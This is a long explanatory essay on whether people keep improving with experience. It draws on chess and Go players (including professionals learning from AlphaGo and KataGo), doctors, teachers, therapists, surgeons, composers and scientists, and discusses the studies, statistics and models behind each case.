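Exhausted training methods could explain a plateau in chess ratings. Engines had already overtaken every human by the mid-2000s. Newer engines that learn with neural networks were less than 30 rating points stronger than programs that were already far ahead, and a pupil may not learn much more from a teacher who is 730 points stronger than from one who is 700 points stronger. Go players, whose earlier programs had been weak, gained much more from neural-network programs.

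The best players may also be near the limit of human ability, or accuracy scores may be near the limit of what they can measure. Some top players reach 97 per cent accuracy over a year, but the last few per cent make a large difference to results. The engine used for grading is rated about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen, who by Elo's formula would score about 17 points in 1,000 games against it. The dip in 2020 and 2021 may have simpler causes, such as shorter time limits and playing from home during the pandemic.

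### Why a player levels off

Over a player's career, a rating can hide improvement because rivals improve too. Suppose a veteran whose rating and true strength are both 1800 keeps meeting a junior who is just as strong but still has a rating of 1600. Under the rating formula, the veteran's expected score is 76 per cent. If they score 50 per cent, they lose about five points a game without playing any worse.

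At the top, however, the effect seems to have been small. Only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov passed 2700 in the early 1970s, while 35 players were above it in July 2026. Yet according to Howard, researchers who compared the players' moves found that a 2700 player today is about as strong as one in 1971. If so, a grandmaster who stays at 2700 for twenty years has stayed at about the same strength, and there are more players above 2700 because more people have become that good.

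Dropout cannot make one person's rating level off, though it affects whose records are long enough to study. Ageing does not explain the earliest plateaus well. Players who later reached the top ten typically joined the list at about 14 and came close to their final level twelve years later, at about 26, which is younger than any peak in the table. By the same calculation, very active players who never became grandmasters came close to theirs at about 32, when ageing may have begun to offset what they were still learning.

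Ratings can't show which of the three remaining explanations is right: the player studies less, studies in a way that no longer works, or has reached a personal limit. Howard favours limits of natural talent, and the busiest players' flat records fit that view, but their records would also be flat if they had spent their time travelling between tournaments and never worked on their weaknesses. The juniors' jump in about 1999 suggests that better methods can raise the level people reach, but those juniors were different people from the juniors of 1990. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to record what players study and then change it for some of them.

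Players may still be having new ideas when their measured performance is flat. Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, had made him "a very different player in terms of style". He had begun to sacrifice pieces for long-term activity, and between July 2018 and October 2020 he went 125 elite games without a loss. Yet his moves in 2018 and 2019 scored slightly lower in engine analysis than those of his best years, around 2012 and 2013. A sacrifice that makes a position harder for both players may win more games without making either player's moves more accurate. Bilalić's team suggests counting how often players make moves never played before in the same position, as researchers have already done for Go.

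## Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

Go is a two-player board game that originated in China at least 3,000 years ago. The players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. White gets a few bonus points, called komi, to make up for moving second.

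In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first computer program to beat a top professional, defeating the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Professionals' opening play had hardly improved since 1950, but it improved markedly once they could study with programs like AlphaGo. Go is therefore a good test of whether a long plateau marks the limit of what people can learn.

### Careers and ratings

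Go professionals usually begin as small children, and the best reach the top young. Ke Jie of China was world number one at 19, according to Fortune (2017). Shin Jin-seo of South Korea was 23 when he won the Ing Cup, a major international title, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shin Jin-seo Wins Ing Cup at Go Olympics*. Three years later, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) still described him as the strongest professional in the world. Lee Sedol was 33 when he played AlphaGo, according to Fortune (2016), and he retired three years later.

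Three stars are too few to establish a typical peak age, but results across the profession suggest that older players were only slightly weaker. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) split professionals at the median age of 27. In 2015 and 2016 the younger half won 53.1 per cent of their games against the older half, equivalent to a lead of about 22 Elo points. Weak players may have dropped out before reaching the older group, so the effect of age could be larger than this.

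Go ratings, like chess ratings, only measure players relative to one another, so they are a poor guide to whether the whole profession has improved. Live in the Future puts Shin's rating 157 points above Lee's 2016 rating and credits the entire gain to training with AI. If the two ratings were comparable, Shin would score about 71 per cent against the Lee of 2016. But Shin might have become stronger than Lee without any computer. Researchers have therefore graded the players' moves instead of relying on ratings.

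### Sixty-six flat years

Before 2016, professionals learned from books, old games and long discussions after their matches. In the corners, where most games begin, they relied on joseki, standard sequences that give both sides a fair result and that players had refined over centuries.

In 2023 Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the player had made. The decision quality index is

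index = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move),

with both win rates in per cent. If KataGo gives black a 55 per cent chance after its own move and 52 per cent after the player's, the player's move scores 97.

The index stayed nearly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose. The researchers adjusted for differences between players, so the yearly changes reflect how the same people's play changed over time. During the flat period, therefore, individual professionals did not, on average, play better openings as their careers went on, although gains by younger players may have offset losses by older ones. The analysis stops at move 60, so it does not cover the rest of the game.

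Shin and his co-authors also measured novelty. They found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in their database, and subtracted its number from 60, so a game with its first new sequence at move 9 scores 51, and one with its first at move 15 scores 45. Scores jumped after 2016, even though they should drift downwards as the database grows and more sequences have already been played.

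Novel moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, they scored about 0.6 points lower on the quality index than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.6 points and novel ones by 1.1, so by these estimates novel moves were still about 0.1 points behind. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported instead that novel moves had overtaken familiar ones.

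### What changed in 2017

Choi's team studied a shorter period in more detail, grading the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, or 749,190 moves. Before the first publicly available program stronger than any human came out in February 2017, each professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a drop of about 30 per cent. The weakest professionals improved by up to 49 per cent and the strongest by up to 45 per cent.

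Younger players gained 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older ones. Their win rate against the older half also rose, to 58.5 per cent between 2017 and 2019. That corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo points, nearly three times their earlier lead.

Other comparisons suggest that the programs were the cause, though a general improvement in training could in principle explain all this. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where there was much less interest in AlphaGo. A 2015 version of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, had no detectable effect on their play.

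Military service in South Korea provides another comparison. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, some of whom had spent at least six months as conscripts with little or no access to Go programs. Players with access improved significantly after the open-source program Leela Zero came out in October 2017, while the conscripts' results changed little. But conscripts could play in at most one tournament a month, and they missed the discussions in which other professionals shared what they had learned from the programs. The comparison shows that something in civilian Go life produced the gain, most likely the programs, but lack of practice may account for part of the difference.

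The same study found that AlphaGo's victory alone barely helped professionals. For a year and a half they could study AlphaGo's moves but only guess at the reasons behind them. Leela Zero let them enter any position and see the chance of winning after each candidate move, along with the continuation the program predicted.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from seeing the program's reasoning. The essayist Karlsson suspects instead that players absorbed huge numbers of examples and stopped relying on rules of thumb that had held them back. A strong amateur replying to the essay points out that both could be true. A player who wonders why the opponent doesn't punish a move can play out the punishment on the screen, see it fail because of one particular stone, and know what to look for next time.

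### A limit on learning or a limit on discovery

More than a thousand full-time experts had played at about the same level for decades, and then improved within about two years. So they had not reached the limit of what humans could learn about the opening. They were competing for large prizes and had good reason to keep trying to improve, but they seem to have lacked a way to find out which moves were good.

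Small improvements are hard to recognize without a stronger teacher. Suppose a professional invents an opening move that raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. Players would need the results of about 2,500 games to tell this improvement from luck by the usual standard of two standard errors. Choi's group counted nearly 70,000 professional games between 2003 and 2021, or about 3,700 a year. If the new move appeared in one game in twenty, collecting enough results would take more than thirteen years. Most players would give up the move long before then, after a few losses it didn't cause.

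Shin's team noticed that the quality of the first ten moves seemed to rise slightly in the 1980s and then fall back. They suggest that players may have found better openings, failed to appreciate them and returned to worse ones. The pattern is faint, and the team offers this explanation only as a possibility, but the pattern is consistent with a limit on discovery.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tracked joseki, the standard corner sequences, using the first eight moves in each corner. The patterns that had dominated before 2017 quickly became obsolete, and one that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7 per cent of the total. Any professional could have learned that sequence in a few minutes in 1990, but nobody knew it was worth learning.

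A plateau in skill can therefore reflect either a limit on learning, where people cannot master something even when a good teacher shows it to them, or a limit on discovery, where they could master it but have no practical way of finding it. In Go, people could distinguish the two only after a better teacher arrived. In a field without one, nobody can tell from the plateau alone which limit applies.

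However, professionals might have found the better openings by themselves in another fifty years. In that case, they were limited in how fast they could discover openings, not in what they could ever discover. They may also have learned to play better moves without understanding them.

### Copied openings or new understanding

The last point is the main objection to optimistic readings of the Go studies. According to Fanatical Futurist (2026), players now train to reproduce the programs' moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasoning behind those moves. Lee Sedol similarly complained in a magazine article that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted by another user in reply to a forum post by smatovic, 2026).

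The joseki data support the complaint. The four most popular corner patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total before 2017 and as much as 37 per cent afterwards. A standard index of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. The best players converged the most. This convergence is compatible with the jump in novelty, because a game can combine common corner patterns in a way that nobody has played before.

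Shin's team anticipated the objection and tested it in five ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 60, by which point 99 per cent of games have reached a new position. Quality rose there too, up to about move 50.
- They examined replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These replies also improved.
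- They looked only at novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These still came earlier in the game than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if the programs had played them before 2016. Novelty still rose, so players were not just repeating sequences from those games.

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale argues that all of these tests misunderstand how players memorise. Players learn local patterns, not whole-board positions. Early in the game the corners barely affect one another, so both players can know the local patterns in a position that is new as a whole. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's own games, the position became historically new on move 7, but by move 36 both players had still made only moves that were memorised in their local context. Players also memorise several good options for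 each pattern, so a move can differ from KataGo's first choice and still come from study.

This criticism seems right about the tests that rely on novelty. It also undermines Karlsson's claim that "human moves" accounted for 60 per cent of the improvement. In Shin's data, 60 per cent is the share of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, not a share of the improvement, and players may have memorised many of those moves too.

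If players had gained a deeper understanding, they should also play better later in the game, when memorised patterns run out, but the evidence for this is discouraging. Shin, Kim and Kim found improvement in each player's first 50 moves and none after that. They counted each player's moves separately, so the gain extends to roughly move 100 of a game that lasts 216 on average, not to move 60 as Tuesdaybornwhale puts it. Choi's figures also show the gain fading. Younger players' extra improvement was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180, which implies an average of about 0.02 for moves 31 to 180.

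The best evidence that the middle game changed concerns style. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They had KataGo predict who would end up with each point on the board, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. Tension is high when many areas depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several. It was higher in professional games after 2016 than before, which suggests that players had become more willing to leave several areas unsettled. This willingness is closer to a concept than to a memorised sequence, because players can apply it in positions nobody has seen.

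But more tension does not mean better play. Beginners' games have the most tension, because beginners start fights all over the board. The rise among professionals began around 2008, when programs were still much too weak to teach them anything, so AI probably did not cause all of it.

Experiments could separate concepts from memorised moves more directly. Researchers could take a popular joseki and add a distant stone that makes the usual continuation a mistake. A player who understood why the usual move works would change it instead of repeating it from memory. Researchers could also teach one group of professionals an idea from KataGo's games, such as when to leave a weak group alone, while another group spent the same number of hours on unrelated games. Both groups would then play unfamiliar positions without a computer. If the first group did better where the idea called for a move they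 had never studied, they would have learned a concept and not just a set of moves.

### How much the improvement is worth

Another objection is that players who imitate programs will score well by definition, because a program determines which moves count as good. This is a smaller problem than it may seem, because choosing KataGo's top move over one it rates almost equally raises the index by almost nothing. Imitation can produce a large gain only where KataGo rates the moves very differently, and a program that beats every human is probably right about most of those differences. Researchers should still check the results with a program trained in a different way.

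The unit of measurement is a bigger problem, because percentage points of win probability make a small gain look large. Tuesdaybornwhale's computer gives white a 44 per cent chance of winning on an empty board with a komi of 6.5 and 60 per cent with 7.5, so one point of territory is worth about 16 percentage points. An improvement of 0.756 percentage points per move, over the 15 moves that each player makes in the first 30, adds up to about 11 percentage points, or only about 0.7 points of territory.

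A difference of 0.7 points can decide a game between two programs that hardly ever make mistakes, but in games between humans, later mistakes usually outweigh it. In Choi's analysis, the programs' arrival raised younger players' chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves explained less than a fifth of that, or about half a percentage point. So the professionals' improvement is easy to measure but has had little effect on who wins.

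### A second plateau

The gain may already have levelled off. Bilalić and colleagues, summarising Choi's research, say it did so within two years at about two percentage points, although Choi's final figures put the largest gain at 1.3. Tension in professional games surged between 2016 and 2019 and then steadied at a higher level. Cerioli's team note that this timing matches an earlier study, which found that opening strategies changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. But these later results measure style and choice of opening, not move quality. Choi's grades of move quality end in 2019 and Shin's in 2021, so they can't show whether professionals have made slower progress since then.

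A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how much room professionals still have to improve. Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo, starting each with a two-stone advantage. According to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), two stones are worth about 17 points, and Shin had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose a long, well-known corner sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by 4.5 points. He also won the third, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called the victory historic, but KataGo had still recovered more than 12 of the 17 points in the second game.

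If professionals have reached a second plateau, difficulty in discovering better moves is a much less likely cause than it was before 2016, because players can now use KataGo to analyze any position in seconds. Shin, Kim and Kim found no improvement in the second half of the game, where good play depends on calculating sequences that will never recur in exactly the same form. Professionals may have reached the limit of how far ahead people can calculate, or they may not yet have found a good way to learn from a program that gives the right move but no explanation.

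## Doctors, therapists, surgeons and teachers

Go professionals improved once a program could grade every move they made, but most people who spend thirty years in a profession get no comparable feedback. In medicine, teaching and psychotherapy, researchers have measured whether patients and pupils do better as practitioners gain experience. The finding that practice explained under 1 per cent of the differences between professionals can't answer this question, because it came from comparing different people. The most useful studies here follow the same people over time.

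### Older doctors

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, reviewed 62 sets of results relating doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or quality of care. In 32 of them, performance fell with experience on every outcome, and in another 13 it fell on some outcomes and stayed level on the rest. Thirteen showed no association, two showed a rise followed by a fall, and only two favoured the more experienced doctors.

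All 12 studies of knowledge found that older doctors knew less. One surveyed 1,211 doctors who had recently treated heart attacks. Those under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited. In a study of 39,007 heart-attack patients, mortality rose by 0.5 per cent for each year since the doctor had graduated. Over thirty years that compounds to about 16 per cent, but the standard error was 0.27, so the true effect could be close to zero.

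These doctors may not have got any worse. Someone who trained in 1970 and remembers it all will still fail a test based on the trials of the 1980s. Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that doctors acquire their "toolkits" in training and don't update them regularly. If so, the older doctors' knowledge plateaued rather than declined while medicine advanced. The review can't show that today's young doctors will fall behind too, because they learned to look for new evidence in a way that earlier generations did not. And most of the studies tested knowledge or adherence to current standards, which favours recent graduates. Nobody had rigorously tested whether older doctors are better at diagnosing complicated cases.

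Older doctors might also get sicker patients. Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) largely avoided this problem by studying hospitalists, doctors who treat people only while they are in hospital and who usually get whichever patients arrive during their shift. They compared doctors within the same hospital, using data on 736,537 admissions of elderly patients and 18,854 doctors. After adjustment, 10.8 per cent of patients died within 30 days when their doctor was under 40, compared with 12.1 per cent when the doctor was 60 or older.

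However, age made no difference among doctors who treated many patients, according to Harvard Medical School. Tsugawa suggests that a heavy caseload maintains the skills doctors build in hospital training. If so, years in practice are a poor measure of experience, because a sixty-year-old who sees few patients may get less practice than a thirty-year-old on a busy ward. But doctors whose skills or health are failing may choose to see fewer patients, which would produce the same pattern.

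*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* lists five changes that happen together as doctors get older: their minds age, they forget what they learned in training, standards change, they see more patients, and some of them specialise. Comparing doctors of different ages can't separate the effects of these changes.

### Teachers and the calendar

Education researchers have tried to avoid such problems by following the same teachers from year to year and measuring how much their pupils' test scores improve. For about a decade, most of these researchers believed that teachers improve quickly at first and then stop. Bill Gates said in 2009 that once somebody has taught for three years, their teaching quality "does not change ...".

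*Productivity Returns to Experience in the Teacher Labor Market* (Papay and Kraft, 2014) shows that this conclusion depended partly on an assumption. A teacher's experience is as hard to separate from the calendar year as age was in the chess records. If a teacher's pupils do better in 2006 than in 2005, she may have improved, or the district may have made classes smaller.

In 2004 the economist Jonah Rockoff dealt with this problem by assuming that teachers stop improving after ten years. Any later rise in the scores of veterans' pupils must then come from changes in the district, and the researcher can subtract that rise from everyone's results. But if veterans are still improving, this method subtracts real improvement too. Suppose that all teachers gain four points a year for their first five years and one point a year after that, while nothing else in the district changes. The method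 subtracts the veterans' one point a year from everyone. Teachers in their first five years then appear to gain three points a year and those in years six to ten appear to gain nothing, so teachers seem to plateau after year five even though all of them are still improving.

When Papay and Kraft tried the method on simulated teachers who kept improving slowly throughout their careers, it underestimated by nearly 40 per cent how much the teachers had gained by year 30. Their own method estimates the effect of the calendar by comparing teachers with equal experience in different years, such as the beginners of 2001 and 2009. It assumes instead that new recruits are no better or worse than they used to be. If recruits have improved, their method counts that improvement as a change in the district and underestimates what teachers gain from experience. Papay and Kraft found signs of this in reading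 but not, by their main test, in mathematics.

Researchers used several methods to estimate how over 3,500 teachers in a large southern US school district improved with experience from 2000 to 2009. In mathematics, teachers raised their pupils' scores by about 0.08 standard deviations more in their fifth year than when they started. Between years 5 and 15 they gained another 0.033 to 0.051, depending on which of the three main methods the researchers used. Later gains in reading were less consistent, and the estimates for teachers with more than ten years' experience are imprecise, since only 73 teachers had reached year 30.

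The older finding was therefore probably wrong about when teachers stop improving, but the later gains are small. A teacher at this stage takes about ten years to add another 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Kraft and Papay (2014), in *Can Professional Environments in Schools Promote Teacher Development?*, found that gains from experience vary widely between teachers and between schools, so a teacher who seems to have reached a personal limit may be partly limited by the school.

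### Therapists who see their scores

The most detailed study of therapists, *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016), covers 6,591 patients treated by 170 therapists at the counselling centre of a large American university. Before every session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life, and the therapists could see the scores. Patients improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations between their first and last questionnaires, comparable to results in clinical trials.

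Patients' improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations for each year of their therapist's experience, so a therapist whose patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations at the start would be at 0.82 after ten years. Measuring experience by the number of patients treated gave the same result, so the decline was not caused by using years to measure practice. Experienced therapists getting harder cases doesn't seem to explain it, because the centre assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free slot, and the decline remained after adjusting for how distressed patients were at the start. The therapists did get slightly better at keeping patients past the second session.

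Following the same therapists still doesn't separate the effect of experience from other changes over the same years. The data span 18 years, and the researchers did not adjust for the year of treatment. If students' problems became harder to treat in ways the questionnaire missed, therapists who were improving could appear not to improve. Half of the therapists also contributed less than 2.6 years of data.

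Of the 170 therapists, 67 had an upward trend. Many of those trends must be due to chance, because half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer. In the statistical model, which allows for these small numbers of patients, the standard deviation of therapists' true yearly trends is about 0.017. If the true trends are normally distributed around the average of −0.012, about a quarter of therapists would really be improving. Even a therapist whose trend was better than 97 per cent of the others' would gain only about 0.2 standard deviations in ten years.

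Later studies agree that experience makes little difference, but not all of them find that therapists get worse. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* describes a 2022 replication that found largely no association between experience and outcomes. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* cites a study of 241 therapists in which patients' improvement fell by 0.03 standard deviations for every 100 clients a therapist had treated. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, 29 therapists treated a standardised patient in role-plays, and those with more years of experience scored no higher for competence.

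Yet Goldberg and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 therapists in which most felt that they had kept developing throughout their careers. They may have improved in some ways, such as understanding their patients better, without those patients recovering any better.

### Surgeons and the first 250 operations

Surgeons show a much clearer improvement. In 2007 Andrew Vickers and colleagues studied operations to remove a cancerous prostate, using records of each patient's risk before surgery, who operated and whether the cancer came back. They measured recurrence by blood tests, which can detect returning cancer before it causes symptoms. Five years after surgery, the cancer had returned in 17.9 per cent of patients whose surgeon had done about 10 of these operations, but in only 10.7 per cent of those whose surgeon had done 250, a difference of one recurrence for every 14 patients.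 Beyond 250 operations there was little further improvement.

A surgeon who does one such operation a week reaches 250 in about five years, with perhaps twenty-five years of work still to come. The plateau may occur because little remained to improve. Vickers's team report in *Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* that the most experienced surgeons cured close to 100 per cent of patients whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate. When it has spread, even a perfect operation may leave some behind. But a surgeon who has stopped improving at removing cancer could still be learning to spare the nerves that control continence and erections, which recurrence figures don't measure.

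Part of the improvement may also come from selection, because surgeons with poor results may give up the operation or get fewer referrals. Records of a single surgeon avoid this problem. *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* describes one surgeon's first 165 keyhole prostate operations, divided into three equal groups. The share of patients with cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue, a sign that some cancer may remain, fell from 29.1 per cent in the first group to 21.8 per cent in the second and 5.5 per cent in the third.

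According to the same review, Vickers's team found that long experience can be a handicap. Among surgeons doing the keyhole operation, those who had previously done the open version had a recurrence rate 12.3 percentage points higher than those who had not. Another study estimated that surgeons trained in open surgery needed 700 keyhole operations to get past the learning curve for complications, compared with 250 for surgeons without that training. Old habits may have interfered, as they do when people learn to touch-type after years of hunting for keys. The newcomers may also have had better training in keyhole surgery.

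The evidence is less encouraging when experience is measured in years instead of operations. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, a meta-analysis, found that patients of old surgeons were about 14 per cent more likely to die than those of middle-aged surgeons, and patients of young surgeons only about 2 per cent more likely. Older surgeons may get harder cases. *Do older surgeons have safer hands?* cites a study of thyroid surgery in which the more experienced surgeons did take on more complicated operations, but those who operated most had fewer complications after the researchers corrected for this.

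### What experience can teach

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offer an explanation for why surgeons learn more from experience than therapists do. Klein had studied firefighters whose snap judgements were excellent, and Kahneman had studied professionals whose confident judgements were wrong. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agreed on two conditions that people need in order to develop trustworthy intuition:

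- The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen next.
- People must have an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units work with signs that reliably predict illness, and they have the chance to learn those signs through practice. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests did, from signs not yet in medical textbooks. Experts who make long-term political forecasts lack such reliable signs, and they did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

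Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and grew more confident as they fell ill.

Surgery meets both conditions fairly well. Anatomy is similar from one patient to the next, a wrong cut bleeds at once, and the laboratory soon reports on the edges of the removed tissue. Surgeons probably learn from these signs rather than from recurrences, which take years to appear and are too rare to help much. A surgeon would need to compare about 190 of their own patients from before a change with 190 from after it to detect a fall in recurrence from 17.9 to 10.7 per cent, by the usual standard of two standard errors.

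Therapists have a harder time learning from feedback. Kahneman and Klein say therapists get good feedback on some short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The therapists in Goldberg's study had new patient scores at every session and still did not improve, so prompt feedback isn't enough. A score can show that a patient feels better, but not whether the therapy, a new friend or the end of exams was responsible. If a new technique added 0.1 standard deviations to patients' improvement, a therapist would need about 970 patients treated with it and 970 without it to tell the gain from luck, because patients vary so much. The busiest therapist in the study saw 360 patients. Go professionals before 2016 had much the same trouble recognising a slightly better opening.

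There may also be less for therapists to gain. Differences between therapists accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in how much patients improved. A therapist who rose from average to the top 3 per cent would add about 0.2 standard deviations to the average patient's improvement. Recovery may depend mostly on the patient, or perhaps no therapist in the study had found a much better method. In another longitudinal study from 2016, therapists had a clearer system of feedback and appeared to improve with experience, so the lack of improvement seen elsewhere may not reflect a fixed limit.

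Kahneman and Klein write that most professionals, including doctors, are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. This may be why no single learning curve describes medicine. A doctor on a busy ward can learn to recognise a patient who is about to collapse, because the collapse soon follows. But the same doctor could give lidocaine after heart attacks for thirty years without discovering that it doesn't save lives, since most patients would have survived anyway.

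## New ideas over a scientist's or composer's career

The job of scientists and composers is to produce something new, and their works are dated, so they leave better evidence of whether people keep having new ideas than therapists and teachers do. Recovery rates and test scores measure only how well therapists and teachers do their jobs. The famous composers Hayes studied took about ten years to write a first masterwork, and other researchers have studied what happens in the decades after that.

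### A stock of ideas that runs down

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2000), in *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise*, describes how output in a creative career typically rises to a peak and then tends to fall. Poets and pure mathematicians tend to peak at around 30 and then decline steeply, while novelists, historians and philosophers often peak in their late forties or fifties and decline very little.

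In the 1980s Simonton proposed a model of this pattern. Each person starts with a fixed stock of potential ideas. They turn some of the remaining stock into rough ideas at a rate a, and turn rough ideas into finished works at a rate b. Their output in year t of the career is then

p(t) = c(e^(−at) − e^(−bt)),

where c is larger for people with a larger stock. With Simonton's typical values of 0.04 for a and 0.05 for b, output peaks after about 22 years and is still at 81 per cent of its peak in year 40. Poets peak earlier than historians because a poem takes less time to conceive and finish than a history of Rome. Age matters only through the starting date, so someone who starts at 35 should peak at about 57.

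If careers could go on indefinitely, the same formula would put output at 14 per cent of its peak in year 100 and below 1 per cent in year 200. These figures depend on the assumption that nothing refills the stock. A decline in output can't confirm this assumption, because illness or more time spent on other duties could cause the same decline.

Simonton's other main claim, the equal-odds rule, is that a creator's ratio of hits to attempts fluctuates at random over a career and does not improve. If one in ten of a composer's works succeeds, and she writes four a year in her forties and two a year in her sixties, she will have half as many successes in her sixties, but each new work will be as likely to succeed as before.

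Simonton suggests that creators can't learn to succeed reliably because they get poor feedback. An audience cheers or boos a whole opera without indicating which features deserved it, critics disagree, and fashions change. A composer also can't repeat what worked last time, as a gymnast can.

### Nine hundred and eleven operas

To test whether creativity grows with experience as other skills do, Simonton collected all 911 surviving operas by the 59 composers who had written at least one that entered the standard repertoire. In total, 139 of the operas had entered it. He scored each opera's success from 35 indicators, such as recordings, performances at major opera houses and space in reference books.

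An opera's success fell with the number of operas the composer had already written in the same genre, with a correlation of −0.18, or −0.11 after adjusting for the composer's age, the date, the language and other circumstances. Success rose with the number of compositions of every kind, including symphonies and songs, with an adjusted correlation of 0.17. The correlation with the total number of operas was slightly negative, so writing operas in several genres did not have the same benefit.

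Simonton suggests that composers can overtrain in one genre, and that varied work protects them from this. Pietro Mascagni's first opera, *Cavalleria rusticana*, was his best, his second was his next best, and audiences eventually booed his later ones. But the links are weak, since a correlation of 0.17 explains only 3 per cent of the variance.

Simonton's selection of composers could also produce a negative correlation, because the sample includes only those with at least one successful opera. Beethoven wrote one opera and is included only because it succeeded, while Donizetti wrote 69 and needed just one success. If every opera had a 10 per cent chance of success, composers in the sample who wrote one opera would have a success rate of 100 per cent, and those who wrote thirty would have a rate of about 10 per cent. First operas would then look much better than thirtieth ones, even if no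 composer had got worse. The benefit of varied work may likewise reflect differences between people, since Mozart could have been better than most composers at both operas and symphonies.

The opera data don't fit equal odds neatly either. After the same adjustments, an opera's expected success rose with the composer's age until 57.

### The most cited paper can come at any point

In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. They put each physicist's papers in order of publication and found that the one with the most citations after ten years was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence. For a physicist with 50 papers, each paper had a 2 per cent chance of being the most cited. If physicists do their best-known work in a particular decade, it is because they publish more papers then.

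Sinatra's team explained this with a simple formula:

citations = Q × p.

Here Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a career, and p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. *Author Impact* (2020) explains how to estimate Q by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracting the average logarithm of luck, and converting the result back from logarithms. If a physicist with a Q of 6 and another with a Q of 2 each write a paper with a luck value of 10, the first gets 60 citations and the second gets 20.

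Q need not reflect talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that some scientists could have many highly cited papers even if success were completely random. In its model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so papers that already have citations collect more.

### Hot streaks

Lu Liu and colleagues found in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) that a person's best works come closer together than they would if luck were independent from one work to the next. About 90 per cent of scientists had a period in which their papers did markedly better than usual. Most had only one, and it typically lasted about four years. For artists and film directors, streaks typically lasted between five and six years. A streak could begin at any point in the sequence of works, so the single best paper still appears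 to fall at random. People did not produce more during a streak, so Q seems to rise for a few years and then drop back.

In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), Liu's team measured how much the style or topic of a person's work varied over time to find out what starts a hot streak. Streaks tended to begin when someone who had been exploring different styles or topics settled on one and concentrated on it. Jackson Pollock, for example, tried several styles before he made most of his drip paintings between 1947 and 1950. Neither exploring nor concentrating was enough on its own. The pattern doesn't prove that exploring causes streaks, since a person who finds something good for other reasons will also stop exploring.

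### Constant odds without new concepts

If a chemist has ten good ideas at 25 and publishes the best first, her most cited paper should come early and her later ones should get steadily worse. Sinatra's result counts against this simple kind of saturation, but not against Simonton's model, in which the chemist draws ideas from her stock in no particular order. As the stock runs down, she publishes less, but each paper is as likely to succeed as before.

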